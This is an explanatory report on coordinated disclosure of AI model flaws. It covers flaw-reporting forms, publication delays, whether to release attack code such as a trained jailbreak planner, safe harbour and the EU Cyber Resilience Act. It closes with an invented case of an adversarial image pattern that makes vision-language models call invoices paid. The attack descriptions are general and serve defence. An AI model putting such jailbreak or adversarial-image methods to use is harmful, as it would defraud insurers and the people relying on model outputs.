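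Telling one developer about a flaw is often not enough, because competitors' models may have the same flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with those competitors. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, used different categories, and mostly recorded only the name of the affected model. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know the model's version and how the tester accessed it, for example through an app or an API. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

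Longpre and colleagues built a single form to reduce this work. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and the tester can send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. If the tester indicates that the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs them to the proper authorities and does not accept the report. The form does not yet handle flaws that spread when people retrain a model, which is the hardest part of the job for open models. Longpre and colleagues leave this to future work.

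How long a tester should wait before publishing a flaw depends on what the delay will achieve. Ninety days, a common period in software security, is a sensible starting point when the developer is preparing a new encoder. If the developer can only issue a warning, a week or two is enough to write one. If criminals are already using the attack, secrecy mainly protects them, and the tester should help get a warning out at once. The tester should state the planned publication date in the first message to the developer, so that the developer can't delay publication indefinitely by not replying.

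Disputes over what counts as a flaw are likely, because seven companies in Piao and colleagues' study excluded some AI flaws as expected behaviour. Cattell and colleagues propose that developers document each model's purpose and limits in advance, and that an independent panel decide whether a reported behaviour falls outside them. Organisers tried the idea at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where participants had to submit statistically valid reports and a panel settled disagreements. A panel would help small research groups most, since a large company can otherwise reject their reports.

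### What attack papers publish

Researchers also have to decide how much of an attack to publish. In their 2023 study, Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that others could misuse their methods against real systems, but they described the attack in full and linked to a public project page. The main text does not mention any advance notice to the developers of the six models.

In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan jailbreaks in which the harm depends on understanding a picture, such as a technical diagram. They promise to release the test set, the evaluation code and the basic design, but not the trained planner's weights, because those "could lower the barrier to misuse". Schlarmann and colleagues, whose paper is about defence, published their code and the repaired encoders.

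The best argument for publishing attack code is that developers need it. A developer that has only a description may build a weaker version of the attack, find that its model resists it, and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. Other researchers also need the code to catch mistakes. Withholding it may not stop a skilled attacker who has the model's weights and a clear description. Zhang and colleagues built their planner by training a small public model on 80 examples, so a capable team could probably build another.

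However, most criminals lack the skills of a capable research team. Publishing software attack code is also easier to justify when users can install a patch first. Many copies of an open model will never be patched, so the usual reason for publishing everything after 90 days is weaker.

These arguments apply differently to each part of an attack. A finished image that works on many models is the most dangerous part to publish, because a criminal can use it without any skill, and it adds little to the scientific record. General code for measuring a model's resistance is the most useful to defenders. A trained attacker, such as Zhang and colleagues' planner, falls between the two. Researchers can publish the method, the success rates and the tests, and share the rest with developers and established laboratories on request.

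Withholding material makes it harder for others to check the result. A tester can give the complete material to an independent laboratory, which can publicly confirm the numbers. The tester can also publish a checksum of the withheld files, so that if they are released later, anyone can verify that they are the ones behind the original claim.

### Legal protection for testers

Testers who report a flaw may be admitting that they broke the developer's terms of use. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and report responsibly. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper also led by Longpre, called for standard flaw reports, shared channels for passing them to everyone affected, and disclosure programmes that offer a safe harbour and cover far more than conventional security bugs.

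Some companies already offer safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67 per cent of policies that mention AI, but in only 18 per cent of those that don't. American copyright law also has limited exemptions for security research, according to Longpre and colleagues.

A developer's promise of safe harbour covers only that developer, so one from Moonshot would not have kept OpenAI from cutting off Agarwal during the K3 audit. Open weights reduce the problem, because testers can attack a private copy without touching anyone else's server. Safe harbour matters more for tests of a hosted service or an agent with real accounts, which are riskier.

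The main objection to a safe-harbor clause for researchers is that criminals would claim to be researchers. A good clause sets conditions that a criminal would not meet, such as using test accounts, stopping on reaching a stranger's data and reporting promptly. It should protect the tester's account as well as rule out lawsuits, because most academics are more likely to lose access to a model than to be taken to court.

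### The Cyber Resilience Act

European law is turning some of these customs into duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software sold in the EU ("products with digital elements"). As Cattell and colleagues note, it requires manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act's duties start, manufacturers must also report any vulnerability they find in a component to the component's maker.

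The Act set an earlier start date, 11 September 2026, for the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer that learns of one has 24 hours to send a first warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. It must also inform affected users. A weakness that a researcher has only demonstrated in a laboratory does not trigger these deadlines.

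Whether the Act covers a model depends on how the model is supplied. If a company sells a claims program that contains a vision-language model, the program is a product and the company has to deal with its vulnerabilities, whoever made the model. The Act's recitals mention adversarial attacks as a vulnerability specific to AI, so the company would struggle to argue that attacks using altered photos don't count. A model that people use only through a website is generally outside the Act unless it supports another product.

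It is unclear whether the Act covers downloadable weights on their own. It covers software components sold separately, but it defines software as "computer code", and a file of parameters is arguably data. It also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. A university that publishes an encoder for free is therefore probably exempt, while Moonshot, which earns money from hosting its open models, is less clearly so. The European Commission could settle this by stating whether weights count as software. Until then, the duty falls most clearly on the company that sells the finished product, though that company often knows the least about the encoder.

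### One encoder, day by day

In this invented case, a tester finds a faint pattern that makes vision-language models describe almost any invoice as paid. It works on all 12 models the tester has tried, which share a popular encoder published by a large company.

**Day 1.** The tester repeats the experiment with 50 invoices per model and adds a control, a random pattern of the same strength. The random pattern has almost no effect. The tester also corrects the draft report, which said the pattern fools "every" model built on the encoder. Even if the 12 models tested were a random sample, 12 failures out of 12 would show with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 78 per cent of such models fail.

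On day 2, the tester writes to the encoder's publisher with the success rates, the affected versions and a planned publication date of day 90. The tester withholds the pattern itself until the publisher supplies a secure way to send it.

Nobody has replied by day 7, so the tester asks a coordinator for help. The coordinator reaches the publisher's security team, which confirms the flaw two days later. The coordinator also searches download pages for models that name the encoder, finds 40 developers and five hosting companies, and warns them privately.

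On day 12, one of the 40 developers on the list postpones the release of a new open model planned for day 15, because it is the only one that can still repair every copy of its model. The hosting companies start checking uploaded invoices for the pattern, which protects their customers but not people who run private copies.

On day 30, the publisher shares a repaired encoder with the developers. The pattern now works on 6 per cent of invoices instead of 90, but accuracy on clean invoices falls from 92 per cent to 88. Developers that used the original encoder unchanged can swap in the new one within days. Those that retrained it have to repeat the repair on their own version, and a few have abandoned their models.

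On day 45, an insurer finds the pattern on real invoices. The coordinator, the publisher and the tester drop the original date and issue a public warning that afternoon. The warning names the encoder and the affected versions but leaves out the pattern. It advises companies to check payment records instead of relying on the model's reading. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company that sells the insurer its claims program in the EU now has 24 hours to notify the authorities.

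On day 90, the tester publishes a paper that outlines the method and reports the results for each model and the cost of the repair. Two outside laboratories that received the pattern confirm the success rates. The developer that postponed its release publishes its model with the repaired encoder and notes the repair on the download page.

By day 180, 26 of the 40 developers have switched to a repaired encoder. The tester keeps the pattern private because the other 14 have not switched and nobody can count the downloaded copies. Any developer can still submit a model and learn what share of invoices it misreads.
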